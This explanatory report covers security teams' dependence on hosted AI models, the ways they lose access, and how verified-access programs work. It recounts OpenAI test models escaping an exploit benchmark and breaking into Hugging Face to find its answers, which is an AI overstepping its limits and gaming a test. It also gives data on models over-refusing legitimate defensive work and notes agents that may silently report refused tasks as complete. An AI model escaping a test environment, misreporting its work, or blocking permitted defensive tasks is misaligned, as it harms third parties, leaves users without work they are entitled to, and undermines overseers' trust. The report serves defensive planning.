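# Preparedness planning for defenders who may lose access to hosted AI

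## How do defenders use hosted AI, and in what ways can they lose it?

Organizations that protect computer systems now do part of that work with large AI models that a few outside companies run on their own servers. These organizations can lose access if the company withdraws it, its servers fail, or its government restricts it. Preparedness planning means deciding in advance how to continue the work without the models.

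A hosted model is an AI model that customers use over the internet. It runs on servers belonging to a cloud company or to the provider, which is the company that offers the model and sets the terms of its use. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way. Their customers never hold the model itself, which consists of billions of numbers (its parameters, or "weights") fixed by training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, so anyone with enough hardware can download the model and run it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that developers cannot recall such a model after release, and counts this as a risk. It is also the main reason a defender worried about losing access would choose an open-weight model.

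Defenders range from volunteers who maintain open-source software to the security operations center (SOC) of a bank or utility, the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. Computers and network devices constantly record logins, connections and programs starting up in logs. According to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a SOC's central tool collects these logs, correlates them, checks them against rules and issues alerts. Analysts then triage the alerts, sorting real threats from false alarms and deciding what to look at first. When an alert turns out to be an intrusion, the team begins incident response, which involves containing the attack, investigating it and recovering from it.

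Most of the tools that security operations centers (SOCs) use are older than language models and run without them. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) asked 444 practitioners what prompts their teams to respond. The most common answers were alerts from security software on individual machines (86%), automated alerts from the central log tool (78%) and reports from users (77%). So a SOC that loses its AI model will usually still receive alerts, but it will be slower to work out what they mean.

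### How far the dependence goes

Crowley's survey for the SANS Institute, a security training organization, found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), based on a second SANS survey of 536 practitioners, reports that active use of AI in security strategy rose from 50% to 78% in one year. In that survey, 27% described their deployment as part of daily operations, and 11% called it mission-critical, meaning that a failure would do massive damage to their security.

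These figures warrant some caution because "AI or machine learning" covers older statistical tools as well as language models, and SANS Institute (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and a dozen other companies as sponsors of the AI survey. Still, the 11% is useful for planning. Most teams could keep working with difficulty if they lost their models today, while a minority say they could not.

In Bromiley's survey, 53% use Microsoft Copilot and 42% use ChatGPT, both of which are hosted, while 34% use custom in-house models and 32% use open-source tools. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organizations. Nineteen used commercial cloud models and seven used models on their own organization's machines, with some using both. The sample is small and mostly European, and the researchers chose people who already had experience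 with language models, so the results cannot be used to estimate how common each option is across the profession.

Some of the dependence is also hard to see. Thirty-eight percent of Crowley's respondents mainly use vendors' AI products unmodified, and Thurner and colleagues note that security-specific tools typically run on general-purpose models. A SOC can therefore depend on a hosted model that it didn't choose and may not be able to identify. Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, argues that security teams have in effect outsourced the "brain" of their operations to a handful of providers.

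### What stops when the model disappears

A loss of hosted AI shows first in alert triage. SOCs had too few people to read alerts long before language models arrived, and they still do. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey in which 55% of alerts are never investigated and only 2% of organizations fully investigate every alert. The survey comes from Dropzone AI, which sells AI to SOCs and has an interest in showing a large backlog, but SOCs have long complained of one. Some large companies now let a model handle whole classes of alert. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that his SOC has automated part of its response to "impossible traveler" alerts, in which one account logs in from two distant places too quickly for a person to have traveled between them. Without the model, those alerts would join a queue that is already too long.

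Reading logs is the most common use of generative AI in Bromiley's survey, at 56%. Much of this work is basic. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a field study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. In the largest group of queries, 31%, the analysts asked for help understanding a command. One of Thurner's interviewees had to read the log of a wireless controller he had never worked with, so he gave the model the device's manual and then the log. Others have a model write their database searches. One said of that feature, "I don't need any technical knowledge," but an analyst who never learned the search language cannot search by hand when the feature is unavailable.

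Losing access to a model is worse during an investigation because there are so many records to review. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public library of AI models, reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded attacker events in hours, a job that would usually take days. A team without a model would need those days, and the intruder might still be in its systems.

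Malware analysis means working out what a hostile program does, often by untangling code that its author deliberately scrambled. Thurner's interviewees liked the idea of a model that summarizes how a program behaves in a sealed test environment, but they called untangling code an "unsolvable problem" for language models. Those interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, and that judgment now looks outdated because by August 2026 Cisco Talos was treating untangling malware as ordinary SOC work that is interrupted when a model refuses. Without the model, the sample goes to a human specialist. Many SOCs do not employ one, since digital forensics is among the functions that Crowley's respondents most often outsource. Until the specialist reports back, the response team has to guess which machines to isolate.

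Finding and fixing software flaws is slower work. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organizations a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for weaknesses in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in roughly the first month, and that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. Openwall (2026), a project that relays security news to open-source developers, quoted Anthropic's count of 1,596 flaws disclosed to 281 open-source projects as of May 22. Anthropic knew of patches for 97 of those flaws.

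A maintainer with a backlog like that loses very little from a week without new discoveries. Losing help with checking reports and writing fixes for a week does more harm, because until a flaw is patched, anyone else who finds it can exploit it, including attackers with capable models of their own.

Defenders also use hosted AI to write detection rules, the patterns that make a log tool raise an alert. Losing that help would take even longer to cause harm. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* argues that the bottleneck in a mature security operations center is keeping detection rules current as threats change, and credits a system of AI agents at a large telecom company with cutting average detection and response times by 40%. If the agents became unavailable, existing rules would keep working, but coverage would worsen over weeks as attackers changed their methods.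 The loss would matter sooner during a live intrusion, when the team may need a new rule that same night to find the intruder's other footholds.

All of this assumes that people can still do the work by hand. One respondent told Bromiley that "when the AI fails, we'll lack the skills to address the security issues." An analyst in Thurner's study feared that a generation of SOC staff would be unable to function without models. Automation can also hide the loss of a model's help, which an analyst at a keyboard would notice but an autonomous agent may not report. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) warn in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that an agent whose request is refused could fail silently and still report the task complete.

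### Four ways to lose access

A defensive refusal occurs when the service is working but the model refuses a defender's legitimate request, or the provider blocks it. This happens because the safeguards that providers use to stop their models from helping with harm (training, filters and monitoring) sometimes block legitimate work. Hugging Face experienced this in July 2026, when hosted models blocked its analysis of the attack on its systems.

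An outage is a technical failure in which the model does not respond or responds too slowly to be useful, as happened again to customers of hosted models in September 2026. Everyone who uses the service loses access, whatever they were asking.

Withdrawal happens when a provider or government decides to end access. It can affect a single account, a model the provider is retiring, or all users in a country. IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* reports that Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models in June 2026 after the Trump administration ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. The models stayed offline for about nineteen days.

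Unlike in other kinds of loss, the model may keep answering after a compromise. An attacker has broken into the provider or tampered with the model, so the defender can no longer trust the answers or safely send it data. The defender loses the model by deciding to stop using it, which may happen well after the break-in. A SOC's model is an obvious target. One of Thurner's interviewees said, "Most data now goes through an LLM, so that's where hackers go."

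| Kind of loss | Warning | Usual duration | Scope | Does it tend to coincide with an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | None | As long as the request contains whatever triggered it | One request; sometimes one account, if the provider flags the user | Yes. Attack material triggers it |
| Outage | None, or a few minutes of slow responses | Minutes to hours | One model or one provider; several providers if they share a cause | Mostly by chance |
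| Withdrawal | None for an emergency order; often months for a planned retirement | Days to permanent | One account, one model or one provider; an order can cover several providers | Sometimes. Fear of attacks can prompt it |
| Compromise | None, and discovery may lag | Uncertain; until the provider can show that the service is clean | One provider and every product built on it | Yes. It is an attack, and the attacker picks the time |

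### Losses that arrive with the emergency

The last column matters most, as a simple example shows. Suppose a SOC sends 1,000 requests a day to a hosted model and has one five-day intrusion a year. The model answers everything in normal times but blocks half of the requests during the intrusion, because they contain the attacker's commands and code. It therefore refuses 2,500 of 365,000 requests, or 0.7%. The service would look very good in a yearly report, even though it blocked half of the requests during the intrusion.

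Now suppose the same SOC gets no refusals, but the model is down 0.7% of the time, or about 60 hours a year. If the outages fall at random, the model will be down for an average of about 50 minutes during the five-day intrusion. The service that refuses requests has the same failure rate over the year, but it fails on half of the team's requests during the intrusion.

The 50% figure is hypothetical, but hosted models do refuse defenders' requests. Campbell and colleagues tested 2,390 prompts from a student cyber-defense competition on models from 2024. The models refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and none for log analysis. Yet hosted models blocked Hugging Face's log analysis, probably because it was submitting real attack commands in bulk. Refusals seem to depend more on the material in the request than on the name of the task, and an emergency produces large amounts of attack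 material.

This makes the danger easy to miss. Cisco Talos sensibly advises security teams to audit how often their AI refuses requests, but a yearly average would have reassured the imaginary SOC until the intrusion. The refusal rate on real attack material is more useful, and a trial run on tidy sample data will not reveal it.

The other losses are less closely tied to the timing of an attack, though none is purely a matter of chance. An attacker can watch a provider's public status page and wait for an outage, and an attack on many organizations at once would send them all to the same few services. Withdrawal falls in between. According to IT Brew, the June order reportedly grew out of concern that people would misuse the models, particularly for cyberattacks. If this one case is typical, governments will be most inclined to withdraw a model when it is most useful to attackers, which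 is also when defenders need it most.

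## Why do hosted models refuse defensive work, and how often?

A request to a hosted model passes through several safeguards, and any of them can stop it. The user sees only a refusal or a worse answer than usual, and often has to guess which safeguard caused it.

### What can block a request

The model itself may decline a request, because developers train models to turn down requests that could help someone do harm. Campbell and colleagues distinguish flat refusals from polite deflections ("I'd recommend consulting a professional") and from "degraded assistance", generic advice that leaves out the details the user needed. An analyst can easily mistake degraded assistance for a sign that the model isn't very good.

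Providers also run classifiers, separate programs that check both requests and answers. In a July test of its models' hacking ability, OpenAI reduced the models' own refusals and, separately, left out the classifiers it uses in its public products (OpenAI, 2026). A classifier can therefore block a request that the model itself would answer.

Some providers reroute a suspicious request to a weaker model. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's explanation that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead when classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). Anthropic tells the user when this happens and argues that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal.

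Anthropic originally planned for Fable to silently weaken its answers when people asked for help building cutting-edge AI. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the backlash, after which Anthropic switched to openly rerouting those requests too. The silent version never covered security work, but it shows that a provider can weaken answers without telling customers.

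Providers can also slow, restrict or suspend a customer's whole account if its traffic looks like abuse, and a responder who uploads thousands of an intruder's commands in one night produces that kind of traffic. Even an ordinary account can be affected for reasons that have little to do with the request. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Fable switched to Opus on the first message of nearly every session for Mike Famulare, a disease researcher, even when the message was just "hello". The trigger was probably something about the account, or background material that his software sent with the greeting.

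Thieves can also harm customers by stealing their API keys, the secret codes that let software use a hosted model and bill an account for it. In October 2026, attackers broke into an older system at OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent. Some customers store API keys in its online Console. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the breach might expose keys for all three companies' models. *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, said developers then found unauthorized charges on their AI accounts.

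OpenCode said on X that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users and linked it to "a large-scale distillation attack". Skeptics replied that this was an ordinary breach and that nobody had shown what the thieves used the keys for. The incident is relevant to account limits, but not to how often models refuse defenders, because it concerns stolen keys. A provider cannot easily tell a thief with a valid key from the customer who owns it, so the thief's use may push the customer over a spending cap or get the account suspended. Revoking the key, as OpenCode told affected users to do, also cuts off every tool that relies on it until someone installs a new key.

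### Why attack and defense look alike

Defensive and malicious requests can be hard to tell apart. An investigator who finds a hostile program asks how it survives a restart, and someone writing such a program asks the same thing, perhaps in the same words. Code review has the same problem, because a defender has to find a flaw before fixing it and then check that the fix works. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Katie Moussouris, who calls this "the find, fix, and test loop defenders run every day" and argues that a developer cannot remove a model's ability to do this without making it worse at fixing bugs. In a test she described, Fable 5 refused a plain request to review code for security issues.

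Users often suspect that safeguards react to particular words. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, security veteran Matt Suiche complained that asking for "secure code" was enough to get a user downgraded, and said the filter "seems to be keyword based".

Campbell's team tested that idea on older models by trying to predict which prompts the models would refuse. They scored each method by how often it rated a refused prompt as more likely to be refused than an answered one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that checked only for attack vocabulary or a claim of authorization scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meaning of the whole prompt, scored 0.827. Those models seem to have reacted to a prompt's general resemblance to harmful requests. Fable's classifiers may work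 differently, but if they don't, a defender can't count on avoiding a refusal by changing a few words.

More fundamentally, the text of a request rarely proves who is asking. An incident responder and an intruder may paste in the same commands, and the intruder can just as easily claim a legitimate reason.

### The Hugging Face case

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented example of safeguards getting in a defender's way. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces part of the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions by an AI agent between July 9 and July 13. The actions were spread unevenly, with 7,677 on a single Saturday, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

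Hugging Face credits its own AI-based alert triage with spotting the attack. But it later admitted that several tools had picked up signals that the system failed to combine or rank as urgent while the attack was under way.

The responders then had to put the events in order, list every credential the agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The agent had scrambled its traffic, so they also had to decode much of what it had sent. This work was urgent because the team could not revoke a stolen credential until it knew about the theft. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets, and decoding recovered four times as many.

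Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure did not name the hosted models that had blocked this analysis, and Fortune (2026) could report only that they came from a leading US company. Hugging Face's longer report of July 27 identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

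Both named models come from one provider, so the case does not show that every leading hosted model would have refused. "A large part" is also not a rate, and nobody can compare it with other figures without knowing how many requests the team sent. Opus, the model to which Anthropic reroutes Fable's blocked requests, also refused. Rerouting therefore did not help this team, whose whole task consisted of attack material, though it may help a programmer who trips a filter by accident.

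The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. With it they decoded the agent's traffic and built a tool for browsing the results. None of the attacker's data, or the credentials in it, left the company's systems. (Whether a smaller organization could do the same depends on hardware and staff, which a later section takes up.)

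Hugging Face's claim that this took hours instead of days is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate, and no team did the same work by hand for comparison. The estimate also covers only the analysis. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident for security chiefs, reports on the SANS Institute's site that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't tell the agent's leftover test code from real malware. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in the story, since its business is distributing open models. But OpenAI, which has no such interest, confirmed the central fact that Hugging Face had already begun containment and reconstruction with open models when the two teams made contact.

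OpenAI was in a position to know because its own models had carried out the attack, which it disclosed on July 21. It had been running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and told Hugging Face about the connection on July 20, a week after the attack had ended.

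A provider had reduced the attacking models' safeguards for a test, so those models worked with few restrictions while the defenders' models kept all of theirs. On July 16 Hugging Face had guessed that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its verified-access program, which checks a defender's identity and then relaxes some safeguards. That may help in future incidents, but it came too late for this investigation.

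Hugging Face wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and shared its experience with the providers. It advised defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model to run on their own machines. Lee also concludes that defenders need a tested model as their fallback and that an exception process does not serve as one.

### What the Scale AI study found

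The best available measurement of how common refusals are is still *Defensive Refusal Bias*, published in March 2026 by Campbell's team at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Its 2,390 prompts come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend against professional attackers. Because all the requests were legitimate, every refusal was a mistake.

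The models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, 6.6%. An open-weight model will therefore not necessarily answer everything.

Differences between tasks were larger. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (setting up a computer to be harder to break into), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% about incident response. The hardening rate is surprising because hardening seems like the least suspicious of the four tasks.

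Models refused more often when students indicated that they were authorized. They refused 21.8% of the time when students used phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise), against 11.6% without such phrases. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as suspicious because attackers so often make them falsely.

That comparison alone is weak evidence, because students may have mentioned their role mainly when they were about to ask for something risky. The researchers therefore had a model rewrite the prompts without the claims of authorization, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but the sample is small. Judging from the published rates, only about one prompt in twenty mentioned authorization, so the drop amounts to roughly ten fewer refusals. The study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts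 with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorization, appears to be based on about ten prompts.

### How far to trust those numbers

The refusal labels are a weak point because Campbell's team counted a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a fixed list, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful report on a suspicious file might contain both. This probably inflates the refusal rates for malware analysis and vulnerability assessment, where such language is normal.

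Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand and judged 35% of them to be refusals, while the phrase list flagged 50%. They conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, which doesn't quite follow. They describe the 200 as a random sample, but the phrase list would not flag 50% of a random sample from a set with 12.2% refusals. They probably drew equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses. If so, their reported 80% agreement means that about 35 of the 100 flagged responses were not refusals, and about 5 of the 100 unflagged ones were.

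Applied to the full set, these errors nearly cancel out:

12.2% × 0.65 + 87.8% × 0.05 ≈ 12.3%

So the overall rate may be about right even though a third of the responses behind it are mislabeled. The rates for single tasks are less reliable, since the errors may not cancel within each task.

The way the study sorted tasks also helps explain why it found no refusals for log analysis, the work that Anthropic's models blocked at Hugging Face. The researchers' software put each prompt into the first category it matched, and it checked log analysis last. A question about logs that mentioned malware, a breach, an exploit or a password went into another category. The remaining log questions contained almost nothing alarming, so the 0% refusal rate should not reassure anyone who has to analyze the logs of a real attack.

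All the prompts were also single questions. In a real investigation, an analyst asks a series of questions, and the earlier exchanges might make the purpose clearer to the model or might add more attack material. The study cannot show which effect is stronger. It also does not show whether refusals hurt the students' performance, because the researchers mention comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score but report no result.

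### What is known about 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the 2026 successors to those models. The closest evidence is Anthropic's statement, quoted by Interconnects, that more than 95% of Fable sessions in early data involved no rerouting. That figure covers all users and subjects. If 3% of sessions involved security work, classifiers could interrupt every one of them and still leave 97% of sessions untouched. The Register asked Anthropic to quantify refusals but got no immediate answer.

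The remaining evidence is anecdote and expert opinion. Understanding AI judged Fable's filters "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model". A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* said Fable flagged his ordinary debugging question as a cybersecurity violation. When he opened a new chat and explained what had happened, he got an apology and an answer.

The 12.2% refusal rate is not a reliable estimate for current models. Newer models are better at working out what a user wants, which should reduce refusals, but they are also much better at hacking, which has led providers to add stricter filters. The current rate for a given team could be well above or below 12.2%, and it probably differs a great deal between providers.

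### Why providers keep safeguards strict

Providers know that their safeguards block some legitimate users, and they accept this partly because the alternative may be to release nothing. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic at first considered models of Fable's class too dangerous for general release because they were so good at finding software flaws. It changed its mind once it trusted the new safeguards. So in June, most defenders could realistically get Fable only with heavy filtering.

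The Hugging Face intrusion supports the providers' case. It happened with refusals reduced and no classifiers in place, and OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the incident leaves little doubt that such models can break into a well-run company when those safeguards are missing.

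Providers also have reason to distrust users who say their work is authorized, because attackers would say the same if it got them help. Proof of authorization has to come from outside the conversation, and verified-access programs try to supply it.

Providers also have more to lose from wrongly helping an attacker than from wrongly blocking a defender. A blocked defender loses time, but helping an attacker may harm other people and lose the provider its product. The US order that took Fable offline in June followed a reported bypass of its safeguards, although Moussouris maintains that the supposed bypass was ordinary defensive work.

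If she is right that finding and fixing flaws are one skill, no filter that reads only the text can block attackers without also blocking defenders, and tuning it just changes how many of each get through. Better filters would still help with obvious mistakes, such as refusing a request for "secure code", but they would help much less when a team's files are full of real attack commands. Attackers can also choose other models, so whether such filters slow them down at all is a separate question about the balance between attack and defense.

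### How a team can measure its own refusal rate

Since the published figures are old or too general, a security team that depends on a hosted model should test how often the model refuses its work. The best test material comes from the team's own past incidents: the intruder's commands, obfuscated code, malware samples in text form, and the questions analysts asked at the time. Published incident reports can fill the gaps. The team must first remove working passwords and customer data, because the material goes to an outside company.

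About a hundred prompts is a reasonable start. They should cover the jobs the team expects to do in an emergency, with some routine requests for comparison. A few should be long and messy, since Hugging Face ran into trouble when it submitted attack material in bulk. The team should send every prompt through the product it uses in daily work, with the same standing instructions. If those instructions describe the model as an authorized security agent, running the set again without that description would help show whether it makes refusals more or less common.

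Sending a hundred pieces of attack material may trigger an account limit, so the team should tell the provider about the test beforehand and run it from an account that daily operations don't depend on.

It also helps to send each prompt several times, preferably in fresh sessions, because the debugging question was refused once and then answered. Two people should then judge the responses independently. A phrase list like the one in the Scale AI study can sort the obvious cases but is too crude for the final count.

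| What comes back | How to count it | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| A complete answer | Answered | An analyst could act on it |
| Vague or partial advice | Degraded | Compare it with a specialist's answer or another model's |
| An answer from a weaker model | Rerouted; judge its quality as well | A notice to the user, or an entry in the software's log |
| A refusal or a filter error | Blocked | The response text or an error code |
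| A warning or limit on the account | Stop the test and contact the provider | Email, or the account's settings page |

For Fable, the log entry to look for is "model_refusal_fallback", as named in Famulare's bug report. A team can also count these entries in its everyday records, at no extra expense, to see whether the filters have changed.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty about the block rate. If the provider blocks 20 of 100 prompts, the true rate for similar material probably lies between 13% and 29%. If it blocks none of 30, the true rate could still be almost 10%. Prompts from the same incident are often similar, so a hundred prompts from one break-in give a less precise estimate than a hundred from ten break-ins.

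The rate per request also understates the problem for automated work. Suppose an AI agent must complete ten steps and cannot reword a request that is refused. If each step independently has a chance *r* of being refused, the agent finishes with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>10</sup>, which is 27% at the Scale AI study's overall refusal rate of 12.2%. Real refusals cluster, so some jobs would finish without a refusal while others failed repeatedly, but a rate that a patient analyst can tolerate may still make an unattended agent useless.

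The team should also record whether people got around each refusal and how long it took. Ten refusals that an analyst can each get past in a minute by rewording the request matter less than one that stops the team from decoding stolen credentials.

Test results go out of date quickly. Anthropic changed how Fable handled one class of requests within days of its release. Teams should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model or announces new safeguards, and run the same prompts through their fallback model. They can then use both sets of results to specify in the incident plan, for each kind of task, which model to try first and how many failed attempts an analyst should make before switching.

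## Do verified-access programs give defenders dependable access?

A security team whose hosted model refuses too much of its work can apply to a verified-access program. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run one. Approval should reduce refusals, but it does not guarantee access. A team that waits for an intrusion before applying may not get a decision until the intrusion is over.

### What each program offers

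OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak. Anthropic's program had a single level until October, when the company split it into three. Google followed in September with Fairwind. The table gives the terms as of early December 2026, from OpenAI's help pages, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. (A red team attacks systems with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a real intruder does.)

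| Program and tier | Who can apply | What the provider checks | Time to a decision | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Identity, intended use, account security | No set target | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | A separate, stronger review | No set target | Fewer refusals on the newest models too, plus the specialized GPT-5.6 Cyber |
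| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Identity, description of the work, login security | Two days | Incident response, malware analysis and similar work on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations | Proof of real testing work, background checks on staff | Two weeks, currently longer | Authorized attacks and exploit development, for up to 75 users |
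| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems | In-depth review with the US government | No set target | The riskiest authorized testing, for up to 25 users |
| Google Fairwind | Google Cloud customers in priority groups | Background checks on the organization | "As soon as we can" | Gemini models specialized for security |

Daybreak Blue covers most of what a SOC does in an emergency, but not on OpenAI's best general models. A Blue customer who chooses GPT-6.2 Astra faces the same safeguards as the general public unless the organization also has Red approval. Red customers need another approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialized model.

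Anthropic is more generous at the lowest tier. An individual open-source maintainer with a paid plan can apply for Defense Access, which includes Claude Mythos 5.2, from the model class that Anthropic calls its most capable for cybersecurity. Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Claude one morning in the spring and approved by Anthropic about three hours later. This is a single case under older terms, and the researcher had public work to show. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails), mass destruction of data and several other uses in every tier. It also warns approved customers that its filters will sometimes block permitted work.

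Anthropic first shared Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, whose members it selected. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company added about 150 organizations in June to the original 50 or so. It looked for partners whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Existing members now move into Specialized Access without a new review for current models.

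Fairwind also favors large institutions. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists governments, operators of critical infrastructure and core technology platforms as the first groups to get access, and reports more than 650 partners. Partners receive Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and CodeMender, a tool that finds and fixes flaws in code. Google also permits malware analysis and reverse engineering, which makes the program useful to more than just programmers. Other Google Cloud customers can run CodeMender with public models.

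Defenders can also get some of a restricted model's help without direct access to it. Since August, Claude Mythos 5 has been available to scan code and suggest patches for customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a user who receives only a patch or an alert has much less chance to misuse the model. This helps defenders fix software, but an incident responder cannot use a code scanner to find out what an intruder's commands did.

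### What happens when a responder uploads attack logs

When a responder sends several thousand of an intruder's commands to a model in one night, the result depends on settings the team may not have checked since it applied for access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, part of its developer documentation, explains that approval applies only to a particular person or service, organization, project, model and product. After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for the right users or project, and the user or the software often has to select it for each request.

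| Setting | What happens to the upload |
|---|---|
| Approved, but with Daybreak off or in the wrong project | Standard safeguards apply, as if the team had never applied |
| Daybreak Blue on, with GPT-6 Sol | The model refuses less, though some blocks remain |
| Daybreak Blue on, with GPT-6.2 Astra, and no Red approval | Standard safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Red on, with a specialized model and no per-user identifiers | The model refuses less, but suspicious traffic can suspend the whole organization's access to it |
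| The same, with an identifier for each user | OpenAI may suspend only the responder, after human review and warnings |
| The same, with zero data retention (OpenAI does not store the requests) | OpenAI may also block single requests, sometimes partway through an answer |
| Anthropic Defense Access on | The model refuses less, but some blocks remain, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees policy violations |

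A suspension would do the most damage. OpenAI monitors for suspicious security activity on models it rates as high or critical cybersecurity risks, and it can cut off access once the activity passes certain unpublished thresholds. The two models it names, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, are open only to customers with Red approval, so OpenAI can suspend even the customers it has vetted most carefully.

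OpenAI refers to a seven-day period for these limits. The recorded attack on Hugging Face lasted five days, so a suspension on the first day could have outlasted it. Customers can ask support to restore access sooner, but OpenAI sets no deadline for a reply. Support will also be reviewing traffic that contains a real attack, and the responder has to show which side produced it.

Even when a safeguard blocks only one request, the customer has to notice the block. OpenAI's software interface returns an error labeled "cyber_policy" when this happens, which a well-built tool can catch. With Astra, a mistaken flag can halt a whole job. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may ask the user to review a flagged action, while a task sent through the software interface stops. An unattended overnight analysis could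 therefore end at its first flagged step.

Other rules could catch a team that changes how it works during an emergency:

- GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered. Responders who move to a clean network, as they may have to after a break-in, will lose the model unless they registered that network too.
- In Anthropic's Claude Console, an organization that exceeds its user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access loses program access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. Adding colleagues in a hurry could cut off the people already working.
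- An outside incident response firm cannot use its own Anthropic approval on a client's intrusion unless Anthropic has separately approved that service. The review takes about a week, and serving clients without approval is grounds for removal from the program.

Applying after an attack has begun may not help much. If Anthropic meets its two-day target, a team can get Defense Access before a five-day intrusion ends. But customers who use Claude through a cloud company wait about five more business days for Mythos, roughly nine days in all. They could still use Opus and Sonnet in the meantime.

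### The August revocations

In August 2026, several users reported that OpenAI had taken away access it had already approved. In the thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) on the company's developer forum, one user wrote that Daybreak Blue had worked for more than a month and then disappeared without an email or a warning. Support blamed a technical issue affecting a limited number of users and told the user to reapply. The user did, and received a message that their identity "couldn't be verified" or that the account was ineligible. Support then said it could not restore the earlier result or change the new one.

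Two other people in the thread described similar losses of access. One had been using the model through Codex the day before. The other exchanged more than 20 messages with OpenAI's automated support, turned on extra account security and verified again, but could not find out why they had lost access.

OpenAI later explained on its troubleshooting page that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It wrote, "This was our error, and we're sorry for the disruption." The explanation suggests that the fault may have let through accounts that OpenAI had not properly checked, which would explain why some people failed the second time. OpenAI does not say so directly, and it does not say how many people the issue affected.

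The episode shows that a defender can follow the rules and still lose access through a provider's mistake. But three forum posts are too few to show how common such losses are, and the notice concerns individual accounts, not organizations. The appeal route was also weak, because OpenAI says support cannot override a verification decision, though it can reconsider a suspension for suspicious traffic. Anthropic has a help form for people who run out of attempts at its identity check and a separate appeal form for banned accounts.

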